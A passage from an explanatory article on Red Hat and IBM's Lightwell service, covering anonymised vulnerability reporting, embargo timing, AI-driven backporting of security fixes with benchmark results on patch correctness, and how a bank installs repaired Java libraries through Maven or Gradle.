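In the sixth step, Red Hat adds a digital signature, as it does for Network packages, and an attestation, which is a record of what it built and how. The bank can't use either to determine whether the patch works.

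Finally, the bank downloads the file from a secured repository, tests it and deploys it. Red Hat tells customers they can deploy Clearinghouse fixes "within hours". A bank with good automated tests might manage that, but Hellekson admits that many customers cannot use the service yet. Their patch backlogs already run to months, and joining would make them longer.

### Removing the bank's name

The bank has good reason to keep its name off the report, because the other members are its competitors and the report shows that it runs software with a serious flaw.

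RedMonk says members submit their findings "with the source identity stripped out". IBM and Red Hat list "applicable anonymized request visibility" among the Clearinghouse's features, which seems to mean that members can see some of each other's requests without seeing who made them. The companies don't explain who removes the name or when.

Red Hat almost certainly knows which bank submitted the flaw, because it has to return a fix and the subscription includes a technical account manager, a Red Hat employee who looks after that customer. The anonymity hides the bank's identity from other members and perhaps from the maintainers.

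A report could still identify the company that sent it after the name was taken off the form. When a Java program fails, it usually prints a stack trace, a list of the pieces of code that were running at the time. By convention, companies name their Java code after their own web address, so a trace from a bank's payment system may contain the bank's name on many lines. Somebody has to find and remove such details without deleting what Red Hat needs to reproduce the flaw.

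Even a report with no identifying details leaves few possible sources if the membership is small. If the only members were the eleven early adopters that Red Hat named in May, each of the other banks could narrow the source down to ten organisations. A bank that knew which of its rivals used the library could narrow it further. The anonymity should improve as more companies join.

### Who gets the fix first

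The seven steps cover one customer and Red Hat. What the other four banks receive, and when, has to come from other statements.

Paying members get a fix before the upstream project does, according to The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos*, which draws on interviews with two Red Hat executives. In Techstrong TV's *Red Hat Lightwell Targets the AI Vulnerability Patch Crisis*, Brian Gracely, who works on product strategy at Red Hat, also describes an "embargoed head start" for members, after which fixes can go upstream. So in the invented case, all five banks should be able to get the repaired 2.4 while the flaw is still secret.

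It is less clear whether Red Hat explains the flaw to the other four or only offers them a new file and says that installing it is urgent. Many banks would want a reason before changing a working system, but every extra detail Red Hat shares makes a leak more damaging.

Subscribers to the cheaper Lightwell Network get no promised date for a fix. Under its *Scope of Coverage*, which sets out what the Network includes, Red Hat chooses which flaws to fix by weighing how severe and exploitable they are and how much other software they affect.

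In RedMonk's account, a fix goes from the Clearinghouse to the Network and then upstream. If Red Hat follows that order strictly, every Network subscriber could download the fix before the public knew about the flaw. The flaw would be very hard to keep secret among so many organisations, especially if the universities and non-profits that get fixes free also received this one early. Releasing the fix to the Network and the public on the same day would be safer, and Red Hat may well do that, but it has not said so.

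In Poireault's list, Red Hat coordinates with the upstream project before it builds the package, but Red Hat says customers deploy the fix before the company contributes the patch upstream. Both can be true if Red Hat shows the patch to the maintainers privately and submits it publicly later. The maintainers would need that early notice in this case because they have to repair 3.1 for everyone else.

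Ashesh Badani, Red Hat's chief product officer, told The Stack that Red Hat has to balance giving customers time to patch against the risk that attackers find the flaw. He said regulators also have specific expectations, but he gave no number of days. OpenUK, a British organisation for open technology, points out that vendors could measure the time between a member receiving a repaired build and the fix reaching the public project. No vendor publishes that figure, or the share of findings that end in an accepted upstream fix.

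### How long the embargo lasts

IBM and Red Hat promise Clearinghouse members an "embargo window" but have not said how long it will last. The best guide available is Red Hat's general rules on embargoes, which cover vulnerabilities of every kind. Red Hat's policy is to prefer embargoes of less than 45 days. In a separate explanation, Red Hat says embargoes typically last under 30 days and are never indefinite.

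Under the general rules, an embargo ends on an agreed date, when the details and the fix come out together. The Clearinghouse instead gives members the fix before that date. Matt Hicks, Red Hat's chief executive, described the change in *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks* (Millward, 2026). Developers used to describe flaws openly because it was so difficult to turn a description into an attack. AI has made that much easier, so Hicks wants to "get patches out first" and share details within "smaller trusted circles". Red Hat already did this for some of the worst flaws, and Hicks says it now has to become the default.

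The general policy also says Red Hat will respect the finder's wishes about timing. In the Clearinghouse, the finder is a customer with its own systems to protect. A bank would want a long embargo if it patches slowly, but would have little reason to care once it has patched. Red Hat has not said whether a Clearinghouse member can set the disclosure date or whether the other members have a say.

If Red Hat delivers the repaired file ten days after the report and the embargo lasts 30 days, the banks have 20 days to install it before the flaw becomes public. Even a bank that took 40 days, the fast end of Cyber Magazine's range of 40 to 90, would finish on day 50, so it would be exposed for 20 days after publication. It would still be 20 days further along than a company that first heard of the flaw on publication day. Badani said that helping customers to patch faster was the subject of "active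 conversations".

An embargo can also end early. If information leaks, for example through a project's public bug tracker, Red Hat immediately discloses the flaw to the public so that customers know about the risk. A maintainer can cause this by accident, because Red Hat treats a flaw as public once somebody makes a change in a public code repository that clearly fixes a vulnerability. In the invented case, a one-line note such as "stop archives from writing outside the folder" would probably be enough to make the flaw public.

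### What the banks gain from one intermediary

Without a clearinghouse, the other four banks might not learn of the flaw until it became public. If their scanners found it too, the maintainers would get five reports of the same problem. A central team can recognise the duplicates and send the maintainers one report with one proposed fix. Gracely says Red Hat can include its test details and an SBOM, and that the maintainers still decide what to do with the submission.

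Sharing also saves money on scanning. AI providers charge by the amount of text their models read and write, so scanning a large library costs money. RedMonk gives the example of OpenSSL, a very widely used encryption library that companies have no need to scan separately.

The largest saving should come from the repair. Gracely says many enterprises share 80% to 85% of the same "software patterns", so one fix may help dozens or hundreds of them. He doesn't define the term, and the figure cannot mean that two banks run 80% of the same package versions. Julio Guijarro, a Red Hat technology chief, told The Stack that customers find "the same library hundreds of times" in different versions and variants. The five banks in the example happen to run the same release. If two of them had pinned 2.2, Red Hat would need a second backport and a second round of tests, though it would only have to work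 out the flaw once.

The banks also avoid maintaining a private copy. Hellekson said a bank that fixes a library itself is responsible for that fix for as long as it runs the application. Each time it adopts another change to the library, it has to reapply its fix and test again. *Scope of Coverage* commits Red Hat to maintaining a fix for Network customers until upstream accepts one, and Clearinghouse members get everything in the Network.

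Red Hat submits its fixes to current upstream projects, but maintainers who have moved on to 3.1 may have no interest in publishing another 2.4. In that case, someone still has to maintain the repaired 2.4 as a fork for as long as banks use it. Badani said Red Hat does not want to own forks while it waits for slow maintainers, and that it might join more projects to help them along. Still, it is surely better for one specialist company to maintain the fork than for five banks to each maintain their own.

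### A valuable target

The Clearinghouse has to store descriptions of serious unpatched flaws, some with working exploits, and records of which customer asked about which version. An attacker who stole both would have ways to break into large banks and a good idea of which bank each one would work on.

Red Hat's general written safeguards are strict. In its current policy, Red Hat promises "strict confidence" for any report of an unpublished flaw and counts telling any unauthorised person as a breach. An older version limits the information to people who need it and forbids sharing it with a partner unless the originator agrees. These rules cover conduct, but IBM and Red Hat have said very little in public about the technical side, such as whether they store the flaws apart from the customers' names or who outside the companies inspects the system.

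Working with partners makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. IBM and Red Hat work with the security company Palo Alto Networks on "virtual patching", in which a network filter blocks an attack before it reaches the flawed software. For the invented flaw, the filter might reject any archive containing a file name that points outside its folder. This helps a bank that needs two months to install the real fix. IBM says network rules, cloud systems and deployment pipelines can be updated at the same time when a fix is ready. But whoever writes the filter needs to know what the attack looks like, and anyone who can read the filter gets a strong hint about the flaw.

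The number of members matters as well. Suppose that each organisation that knows about a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, and that leaks are independent of each other. The 1% is made up, but it shows how quickly the risk grows. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5% with five organisations

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% with a hundred

The obvious defence is to tell only the members who run the library. Then only five banks, the maintainers, Red Hat and perhaps a partner or two would know about this flaw, however many companies joined. This would hardly help with a library as common as Log4j, because nearly every member would need to know. Hicks's "smaller trusted circles" also fit awkwardly with the October decision to open the Clearinghouse to enterprises in every industry, although IBM and Red Hat still call it "selective" and admit only eligible organisations.

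Red Hat has experience with embargoes, but it has made mistakes with them. In *Red Hat’s disclosure process*, Danen (2018) expressed regret after a flaw in Docker and three other container tools became public before some of the affected upstream projects had heard about it, and said the company would review what had gone wrong. Lightwell's catalogue covers thousands of package versions, compared with the four tools in that case.

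### What the patch gives away

Even if nobody discloses the flaw, the repaired file reveals a lot about it. The original source code of version 2.4 is public, and customers receive the source of the repaired 2.4. Anyone with both can use a standard tool to list the lines that differ. Nearly all of those lines are part of the fix because it was backported to 2.4, whereas in an ordinary upgrade from 2.4 to 3.1 it would be mixed in with thousands of other changes.

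An attacker then has to work out what the old code did wrong and write an exploit. Hicks said AI is good at this too, and that flaws which were not really exploitable five years ago are "now trivially exploitable".

Attackers exploited flaws quickly even before the current AI models. SC Media reports that Fortinet patched a critical flaw in FortiNAC, its network security product, in February 2023. Researchers published a demonstration exploit the following week, and attacks using modified copies of their code began six days later. The time from patch to attack was about two weeks, less than the banks have in the example above.

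For this reason, Clearinghouse members need to install a release quickly, even while the embargo holds. Red Hat offers fixes that customers can install in hours, and network filters for those who can't. A member gets most of the benefit by installing the repaired 2.4 in the first few days, whereas waiting two months leaves the flaw in place after the member has already shared details of its weak spot.

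The flaw may not stay secret. The bank found it with a scanner, and Duffy warned that attackers can use the same tools to find flaws and generate exploits for them. The embargo does not hinder an attacker who has already found this one, and meanwhile other users of the library keep running it without a warning.

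## How AI writes and tests a fix for an old version

IBM calls the system that produces Lightwell's patches a "remediation engine". In July, IBM said the engine was "already live and operating at scale" and combined "frontier and open AI models with human engineering expertise". Frontier models are the most capable ones, such as Mythos, and usually run on their developers' servers. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines, which would make sense for a flaw still under embargo. An automated pipeline uses the models to find flaws, check that they are real and write fixes for particular old versions.

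IBM and Red Hat have not named the models in the engine, published an error rate for its patches or said what share of the patches a person reviews. In October IBM wrote of "AI-assisted engineering workflows", which could mean that engineers write each patch with some help from AI or that they approve AI-written patches in bulk.

Other companies also disclose little about how their tools work. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* that Google's CodeMender and OpenAI's Aardvark are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily tell whether their designs would work on other software.

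The bank doesn't have to run these models itself. It receives ordinary Java, which it can read and test without knowing what wrote it. In the RedMonk interview, Hellekson and Governor discussed why a fix should end up as deterministic code, which does the same thing every time.

### Backporting step by step

Researchers have built similar systems and published how they work, so the general method is no secret. Take the invented library that unpacks archives, and suppose that a fix now exists for the current release, 3.1, while the bank still runs 2.4. The fix changes one method, a named block of code that decides where each unpacked file goes. Lines with a minus sign are removed and lines with a plus sign are added:

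```diff
 Path resolveEntry(Path folder, String name) throws IOException {
-    return folder.resolve(name);
+    Path target = folder.resolve(name).normalize();
+    if (!target.startsWith(folder)) {
+        throw new UnsafeEntryException(name);
+    }
+    return target;
 }
```

The old line simply joined the folder and the file's name. But a name can contain `..`, which means "go up one folder", so a file could end up somewhere else. The new code works out the final location first and refuses to continue if it lies outside the folder. (The example assumes that `folder` is already a full path with no `..` in it.)

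In version 2.4 the same method has another name:

```java
Path entryPath(Path dir, String name) throws IOException {
    return dir.resolve(name);
}
```

A standard patching tool searches for the lines around the change. It finds no `resolveEntry` in 2.4, so it gives up. An AI system can go further:

1. It decides whether 2.4 has the flaw at all, since the maintainers might have introduced it later. Here it unpacks the trigger, the specially made archive, with 2.4 and sees a file land outside the folder. If nothing had happened, that would not prove 2.4 safe, because an older version may need a slightly different trigger.
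2. It looks for the code that corresponds to the fix. The project's Git history, a record of every change to the code, shows that the maintainers renamed `entryPath` to `resolveEntry` in version 3.0.
3. It adapts the change by putting the new lines into `entryPath` and replacing `folder` with `dir`.
4. It compiles the result, which means translating the code into a form the computer can run. This fails, because `UnsafeEntryException` did not exist before 3.0. The AI reads the error message and uses the more general `IOException` instead.
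5. It runs the tests that came with 2.4, to check that the library's other features still work.
6. It unpacks the trigger archive again and confirms that the library now rejects it.
7. A person reviews the patch.

The backport then looks like this:

```java
Path entryPath(Path dir, String name) throws IOException {
    Path target = dir.resolve(name).normalize();
    if (!target.startsWith(dir)) {
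        throw new IOException("Entry outside folder: " + name);
    }
    return target;
}
```

*PortGPT* (2025) describes a similar system, which gives a language model tools for viewing code, finding a function by name and tracing changes through the Git history. The system sends compiler errors back to the model for another try, and runs the trigger and the project's tests where they exist. In one example, the fix for a Linux flaw changed a function that the older version did not have. The model found in the Git history that the developers had moved the code from a different function in another file, so it put the fix in that earlier function.

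All of this requires an existing fix to copy. If nobody has repaired the flaw yet, the engineers and their AI tools have only the trigger and the source code to work from.

### Passing the tests and being correct

A wrong patch can pass every check in the list. Suppose version 2.4 has a second method that handles only archives arriving over a network and has its own line for joining the folder and the name. The maintainers merged the two methods in 3.0, so their fix covers both uses, but the backport above covers only one. The trigger archive comes from a file on disk, so it never reaches the second method. The patch compiles, the tests pass and the library rejects the trigger archive, but an attacker can still exploit the flaw with an archive sent over the network.

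*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of testing by replay. A patch can pass every test and still leave the underlying defect reachable by another path through the program.

A patch can also break something that used to work. An AI might write a simpler check:

```java
if (name.contains("..")) {
    throw new IOException("Entry outside folder: " + name);
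}
```

This stops the trigger archive, but it also rejects a harmless file called `report..final.csv`. If none of the library's tests uses such a name, the bank may not notice the problem until an overnight import fails.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Apache Commons Compress, a real Java library for archives. An AI-written patch was supposed to check where links inside an archive pointed, but it also rewrote relative links as absolute ones, which could break if someone moved the unpacked folder.

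*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) explains what each kind of check tests. The last column of the table below applies this to the archive library.

| Check | Question it answers | What it could miss here |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Is the code still valid? | Both mistakes |
| Replaying the trigger | Does the known attack still work? | The second method |
| Running the existing tests | Do features that already had tests still work? | The rejected file name |
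| Running the test the maintainers wrote for their fix | Does the patch behave as they intended on similar inputs? | Code that exists only in 2.4 |

Backporting has an advantage in the last row because maintainers of mature projects often add a test when they fix a flaw, but someone still has to adapt that test to the old version.

Another option is to run the AI's patch and a human-written fix on the same inputs and look for differences. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews a study that did this with 877 patches for ordinary bugs, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. The comparison flagged 260 patches, most of which the extra tests had not caught. But when people examined 77 of the flagged patches, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. It can be hard to tell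 what a program should do with an unusual input, even when a person can see both versions.

### How often AI backports work

PortGPT had a success rate of 89% on 1,815 Linux kernel patches, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. But about three-quarters of those patches needed no change to their content and at most had to go in a different place. On 146 harder patches from 34 programs, its success rate was 62%. The researchers also tried 18 recent patches on an older Linux version. *PortGPT* reports that nine worked, and Linux developers accepted all nine.

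Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, tested PortGPT and several rivals on 634 newer cases in the languages C and C++. PortGPT did best, but its success rate depended heavily on how much the code had changed between versions:

| What the old version needed | PortGPT's success rate |
|---|---|
| The same patch in the same place | 85.2% |
| The same patch in a different place | 74.4% |
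| Different names | 49.4% |
| Different logic or structure | 24.0% |

Even the small example of the renamed method in the archive library would probably count as "different names", a group where PortGPT failed about half the time. The researchers examined a sample of 120 failed attempts by the various tools on the two harder groups. In 45% of them, the tool put the change in the wrong place or produced a malformed patch. In another 39%, it made only part of a change that had to span several functions or files.

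These rates may be somewhat too low, because Yang and colleagues counted a patch as successful only if it closely matched the developers' own backport, so a correct patch that took a different approach could be counted as a failure. They could run the trigger and the tests in only 45 cases, and PortGPT's patches passed both in 36.

Neither study included Java. *BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025), the most relevant test for Lightwell, collected 202 backports that maintainers had made, 67 of them in Java. The AI received the original fix and both versions of the code. To succeed, its patch had to pass the tests that had failed because of the flaw without breaking any that had passed before.

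The best AI agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, solved 91% of the Python cases but only 46% of the Java ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 63% of the Java cases when the researchers told it exactly which files to change. Much of the difficulty seems to have been finding the right place in a large Java project.

The 46% is probably too pessimistic for a well-designed pipeline. In 43 of the 67 Java cases, neither the patch nor the code around it had to change, so an ordinary patching tool should have been able to copy the fix across. The agent solved only 23 of those 43. It solved 8 of the other 24. A system that copied the patch wherever it fitted, and used the agent only for the rest, could have solved

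(43 + 8) / 67 ≈ 76%

if copying worked in all 43 cases. Zhong and colleagues did not test this combination.

They tested Mystique, an older specialised tool, and it failed on 39 of the Java cases. In 29 of those failures, its patch passed the tests for the flaw but broke something that had worked before. Earlier studies had judged such tools by how closely their patches resembled human ones, and Zhong and colleagues say that measure hid the damage. Yang and colleagues rechecked published results using 600 older patches. On the subset suited to Mystique, its success rate fell from a reported 92% to 15%, partly because they applied a stricter standard.

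### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of AI that writes fixes from scratch was a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in real open-source projects without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws so that the AI models could not have seen the answers in training.

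DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems together found 54 of 70 known flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task, such as finding or fixing a flaw, cost about $152. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom belonged to the winning team, count 63 scored flaws, 23 of them in Java.

People checked the patches by hand after the final. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a patch that only stopped the trigger and passed the tests was "plausible", but the organisers wanted correct patches. Among the more accurate finalists, 16–21% of the submitted patches were wrong. Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler AI agents on the same flaws. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were wrong.

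The more accurate systems tended to use extra checks. Some tested the patch against several triggers for the same flaw, some ran the patched program on random inputs for a few minutes, and some had an AI model criticise the patch. These checks would all be useful to Lightwell, but IBM has not said whether it uses them.

Newer models fix more flaws. In February 2026, members of the winning team gave the 63 flaws to ten combinations of AI model and coding agent and reviewed all 630 results by hand. According to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), the best combinations correctly fixed about 45 flaws (71%), up from 33 (52%) for an agent with a 2025 model. But 20–40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong.

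Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of error, sometimes putting one patch in several groups. The most common error, with 55 entries, was changing the program's normal behaviour. Another 38 entries were for patches that hid the symptom without fixing the cause, and 28 were for safety checks that were too weak. For one vulnerability, a variant of Log4Shell, the correct fix was to switch off the feature that looks things up at outside addresses, but many agents kept it and only restricted which kinds of connection it could use.

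The same researchers found a fairly cheap way to get better patches, which was to have several agents each write one for the same flaw and ask another AI to pick the best. The patches it picked were usually better than those of any single agent, and three candidates were about enough.

Results that rely on automatic checks alone tend to overstate how many flaws were repaired. Xu and colleagues gave 19 of the competition's Java flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it repaired 16, while the best specialised system repaired 13. The projects included Log4j, Commons Compress and the document library PDFBox. But they counted a patch as correct if the input that had triggered the flaw no longer did so and the code passed its tests. If 20–40% of the 16 patches were wrong, as in Team Atlanta's experiment, the real number of repairs would be between about 10 and 13.

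### How far the results apply to Lightwell

The competition covered relevant software, including Log4j and Commons Compress, which are libraries that a bank might well run. But even the newest models in these tests are older than Mythos, and the improvement since 2025 suggests that IBM's engine could do considerably better if it uses current models. Lightwell also has engineers who can step in, whereas the finalists' systems had to work alone.

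Other differences make Lightwell's task harder. Zhong and colleagues could study only backports that maintainers had chosen to make, and most of those reached back no more than one major version. Lightwell's customers want fixes for versions that the maintainers have abandoned, perhaps many years ago. These versions may have few tests and be difficult to build. The researchers dropped a few projects because they couldn't get every old version running, but a company can't as easily drop a project that a customer is paying it to fix.

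The systems in the competition and in Team Atlanta's tests also had good clues. Team Atlanta's agents, for example, received an input that triggered the flaw and a log showing where the program crashed. *Prism* (2026) describes a newer system that fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the competition (84%), but only 13 of the 21 (62%) where the log didn't mention the place that needed fixing. Seven of the Java flaws in the competition went unpatched. Four were infinite loops, which leave little trace of where the problem is.

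These results show that automatic checks let many wrong patches through, which makes human review very important, but they don't measure Lightwell's own error rate. Suppose 1,000 of Lightwell's patches pass every automatic check and 20% of them are wrong. Customers would receive 200 bad patches if nobody reviewed them, but 20 if engineers reviewed them all and caught nine in ten of the mistakes. The 20% comes from the best results in Team Atlanta's tests and the nine in ten is made up, but the share of patches that a person reviews could easily matter more than the choice of model.

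IBM should have enough engineers to review the patches. Zhang and colleagues needed about one person-week to check the 57 passing patches from one of their agents. At that rate, it would take about 114 person-weeks to review 6,500 patches, one for each package in the launch catalogue. A million patches would take about 17,500 person-weeks, or less than a week for each of the 20,000 engineers. Real reviews would probably be slower, because the researchers were security experts who already knew about the flaws, and an engineer may first have to learn an unfamiliar library. Even if each review took ten times as long, 100 engineers could review the 6,500 patches in about 11 weeks.

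## How a company installs a repaired Java library

After Red Hat builds and signs a repaired library, the bank must install it in its own application. For a Lightwell Network customer, most of this work is in the build file, which lists the application's dependencies. The bank does this largely alone, because the subscription excludes technical help with applying patches.

Take a small invented application that imports account statements. Its developers chose one dependency, `file-import`, which brings in three more:

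```
statement-importer
└── file-import 5.2
    ├── archive-lib 2.4
    │   └── checksum-lib 1.1
    └── date-reader 1.8
```

Here `archive-lib` is the flawed library that unpacks archives. The maintainers fixed it in version 3.1.1, but `file-import` 5.2 works only with version 2. The bank's own build file doesn't mention `archive-lib`.

### Connecting to the Lightwell repository

The bank can first use Lightwell Lens to check which of its dependencies the Network's catalogue covers, according to Red Hat's *Get started with Lightwell Network*. If `archive-lib` 2.4 is not in the catalogue, there is no repaired version to install.

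Java build tools such as Maven and Gradle normally download dependencies from Maven Central, a public repository. Red Hat offers two more repositories for each language, and its *Get started* (2026) compares them.

| | Validated | Remediated |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Packages that match the upstream release | Old versions with backported security fixes |
| Who it is for | Companies that want proof of origin but don't need a patch yet | Companies that need a fix without an upgrade |

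The bank needs the Remediated repository. A developer creates a service account, which is a login for software, and receives a username and a token that works like a password. In Maven, the developer puts the repository's address and these credentials in `settings.xml`. In Gradle, the developer puts the address in the build file, above Maven Central. Red Hat's *Configure your Java build tool to use the Lightwell Network repository* warns customers to keep the credentials out of the build file, since anyone who can see the project's code could read them there.

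The build still gets everything else from the public repositories. Large companies often run a repository manager, an in-house store that fetches packages for all their applications. They can connect Lightwell to that store instead of setting it up on every developer's computer.

### Recognising a repaired version

The next build will still use the flawed `archive-lib` 2.4, because the repaired version has a different number. Red Hat adds a suffix to the original number, so the first repaired version would be `2.4.rhlw-00001`. If Red Hat later fixes a second flaw in 2.4, it publishes `2.4.rhlw-00002`, which contains both fixes.

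A build pinned to an exact version, such as 2.4, keeps using that version until a person or a script changes the request. Red Hat's *Patch delivery lifecycle* promises that customers "automatically receive" new packages the next time their build looks for dependencies, which can't be true for these builds. Its promise of "minimal to no modifications" to application code is fair, because the change is in the build file. Red Hat's Java instructions tell developers to add the repaired dependency to the project and confirm that the suffix appears.

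This is inconvenient, but it also means that no new code enters the bank's application without a visible change to a file.

### Replacing a transitive dependency

A developer could edit one line if the bank had chosen `archive-lib` itself, but `file-import`, which somebody else maintains, requests version 2.4. *Manage Java transitive dependencies with Lightwell rebuilds* (Marušák, 2026) says that many development teams get stuck at this point, because an application can have hundreds of libraries that nobody on the team chose.

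Maven lets an application overrule its dependencies. The developer adds this to the build file:

```xml
<dependencyManagement>
  <dependencies>
    <dependency>
      <groupId>org.example</groupId>
      <artifactId>archive-lib</artifactId>
      <version>2.4.rhlw-00001</version>
    </dependency>
  </dependencies>
</dependencyManagement>
```

Maven now supplies the repaired version whenever a package in the tree requires `archive-lib`. `file-import` doesn't change. Gradle, the company behind the build tool, gives a real example. The web framework Spring Boot brings in version 1.12.0 of the `micrometer-observation` library, and an entry like the one above replaces it with 1.13.0.

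That is manageable for one library, but an average application has about 750 transitive dependencies, so a bank would want to automate it. Marušák offers three strategies for handling them, and Red Hat highlights scripted pinning, in which a script generates the list of versions.

Maven calls such a list a bill of materials, or BOM. Red Hat describes it as a file that groups versions known to work together. A Maven BOM tells the build which versions to use, whereas a software bill of materials (SBOM) records what a piece of software contains.

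A simple script could generate the BOM in four steps:

1. It asks Maven for the full tree of dependencies.
2. It looks up each package and version in the Remediated repository.
3. Where repaired builds exist, it picks the one with the highest number after `rhlw`.
4. It writes those versions into a BOM and saves the file with a date or version number.

The application then imports the BOM inside its own `dependencyManagement` block:

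```xml
<dependency>
  <groupId>com.examplebank</groupId>
  <artifactId>lightwell-pins</artifactId>
  <version>2026.11.03</version>
  <type>pom</type>
  <scope>import</scope>
</dependency>
```

Red Hat recommends generated BOMs for auditability. If an auditor asks when the bank replaced `archive-lib` 2.4, the bank can point to the first BOM that lists the repaired version and the first release of the application that used it.

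Applications with different pinned versions of a library need different BOMs, because a BOM can hold only one version of each library. If the whole bank shared one BOM, any application still using `archive-lib` 2.2 would be upgraded to the repaired 2.4, with the risks that the bank was paying to avoid.

An old pin can also cause problems. If the bank later moves to `file-import` 5.3, which needs `archive-lib` 2.6, the BOM would still hold the library at 2.4 and the application might fail. Maven's optional `requireUpperBoundDeps` rule stops the build when a pinned version is lower than one that another package requires.

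When an application and one of its dependencies ask for different versions of a library, Gradle normally chooses the higher one. It ranks a version with an extra part made of letters below the same version without it, so `2.4.rhlw-00001` counts as lower than 2.4. If a developer only adds the repaired version to the build file, Gradle should therefore pick the flawed one that `file-import` requests. The developer can prevent this by declaring the repaired version with the keyword `strictly`, which rules out the others.

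Red Hat's setup page for Java doesn't mention this problem, but the check it recommends would reveal it. The developer runs `gradle dependencies`, or `mvn dependency:resolve` in Maven, and looks for the suffix in the output.

### Testing the replacement

Parzygnat (2026) says in *Test Lightwell dependency upgrades locally* that developers waste hours testing upgrades because they depend on remote test systems and slow automated builds. To address this, Red Hat offers a demonstration project that developers can run on their own computers. It uses Artifactory, JFrog's repository manager, and Podman, which runs programs in isolated containers.

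For the statement importer, a developer would run the application's existing tests and then import a batch of old statements, including some with odd file names. A name like `report..final.csv` would expose the overly strict patch that rejects any name with two dots in a row. Red Hat also tests its packages for compatibility, but it can't test them with the bank's private code.

If a test fails, the bank may have to find the cause itself. Red Hat's terms exclude debugging customers' applications and fixing ordinary bugs in upstream libraries. They don't specifically cover a bug that Red Hat's own patch introduces, although it would be odd for Red Hat to refuse to fix one.

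A bank with many applications can't test every change by hand. Red Hat's online demonstration shows how an invented company, Acme Corp, might handle changes to its 29 applications. Overnight, Lightwell's fixes for 14 CVEs lead to 298 changes. An automated system merges 286 (96%) into the code and leaves 12 for a person to review. For example, it merges a change to an internal staff-benefits application automatically, but a person must approve a change to the wire-transfer service.

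Sorting changes by risk makes sense, but automatic merging is only as safe as the tests used to check the changes. Many of the wrong patches in Team Atlanta's experiments had passed every automatic check. Red Hat says people validate all of Lightwell's AI-generated patches before release, which should catch some of these mistakes. Red Hat doesn't explain whether "human validation" means an engineer reads each patch or only looks at the test results.

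### What the signature and other files prove

Each Java package comes with several files that help the bank decide whether to trust it.

| What the bank receives | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Red Hat signed this exact file | Whether the fix works |
| Provenance attestation | Which source and build system produced the file | Whether the source is free of flaws |
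| SBOM | Which components the package contains | Whether those components are safe |
| Source code | What Red Hat changed | Nothing, until somebody reads or tests it |

The signature protects the bank if somebody swaps the file on its way from Red Hat, but not if the file was already bad when Red Hat signed it. In 2020, intruders tampered with SolarWinds' build system to add a back door to its network-management software, which the company then signed and sent to thousands of customers.

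The attestation addresses that kind of attack. Red Hat says it builds packages in both repositories to Level 3 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard. Level 3 requires a build system that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys away from the code it is building. These protections make it much harder for an intruder to alter a package or forge its record, but a badly written patch would still pass through.

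Lightwell also uses Sigstore and in-toto, two open systems for signing software and recording how it was built, according to InfoQ (2026). So a bank should be able to check a package with widely available tools rather than relying on Red Hat's own.

According to Red Hat's *Get help with the Lightwell Network*, the SBOM and attestation for a Java library are in the same directory as the library. For Python, the SBOM is inside the package and the attestation has its own web address. Java SBOMs use the CycloneDX format and Python SBOMs use SPDX, so a company that uses both languages needs tools that can read both formats.

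Only the source code helps the bank judge the fix itself. An engineer can compare it with the original 2.4 to see the few lines that changed in `entryPath`, and might notice that the patch missed the second method, which handles archives that arrive over a network. Few banks will do this for hundreds of libraries, so most will rely on Red Hat's review.

### Why a scanner may report a flaw that Red Hat has fixed

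Many vulnerability scanners look up a library's name and version in a database rather than examining how the library works. Suppose the database lists every version of `archive-lib` before 3.1.1 as vulnerable. A scanner treats `2.4.rhlw-00001` as earlier than 3.1.1 and reports the flaw, so the bank's security dashboard still shows it after the bank has installed the fix.

A scanner can also miss a real flaw, which is worse than a false alarm because nobody knows to look for it. In *Version matching / sorting fails for maven with string suffix*, a post on the software company Inedo's forum, a user reported that vulnerability matching didn't work for Java versions with a text suffix, such as `2.3.23.Final`, and suspected that the tool was sorting the versions wrongly. This is only one report, and Lightwell uses a different suffix, but a scanner with the same problem could miss flaws in Lightwell's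 packages.

The bank shouldn't tell its scanner to ignore everything with `rhlw` in the name. Suppose researchers find a second flaw in `archive-lib` 2.4 a month later:

| Installed version | First flaw | Second flaw |
|---|---|---|
| `2.4` | Open | Open |
| `2.4.rhlw-00001` | Fixed | Open |
| `2.4.rhlw-00002` | Fixed | Fixed |

Red Hat provides the data a scanner needs to match each fix to a build in two machine-readable formats. OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) records list the versions that a flaw affects and the version that fixes it. VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statements let a supplier declare whether a flaw affects a particular product or the supplier has fixed it. With either format, a scanner can mark the first flaw as fixed in `2.4.rhlw-00001` and keep warning about the second.

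This works only if the bank's scanner reads Red Hat's data. IBM says the Network "complements existing vulnerability scanners", but that does not guarantee that every scanner will recognise the repaired versions. A bank should test this with one package before it replaces hundreds. A "fixed" label in the scanner comes from Red Hat's own statement, so it is no more independent than the signature.

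Timing could also cause confusion. *Patch delivery lifecycle* lists public disclosure as the last step, after customers have deployed the package and Red Hat has sent the fix upstream, and groups the release of VEX and OSV data with it. If Red Hat follows this order for an unpublished flaw, Network customers would receive the repaired package before their scanners could flag the flaw. But the list may not be strictly chronological, because it also puts Red Hat's testing after distribution, while a note on the same page says that testing comes first.

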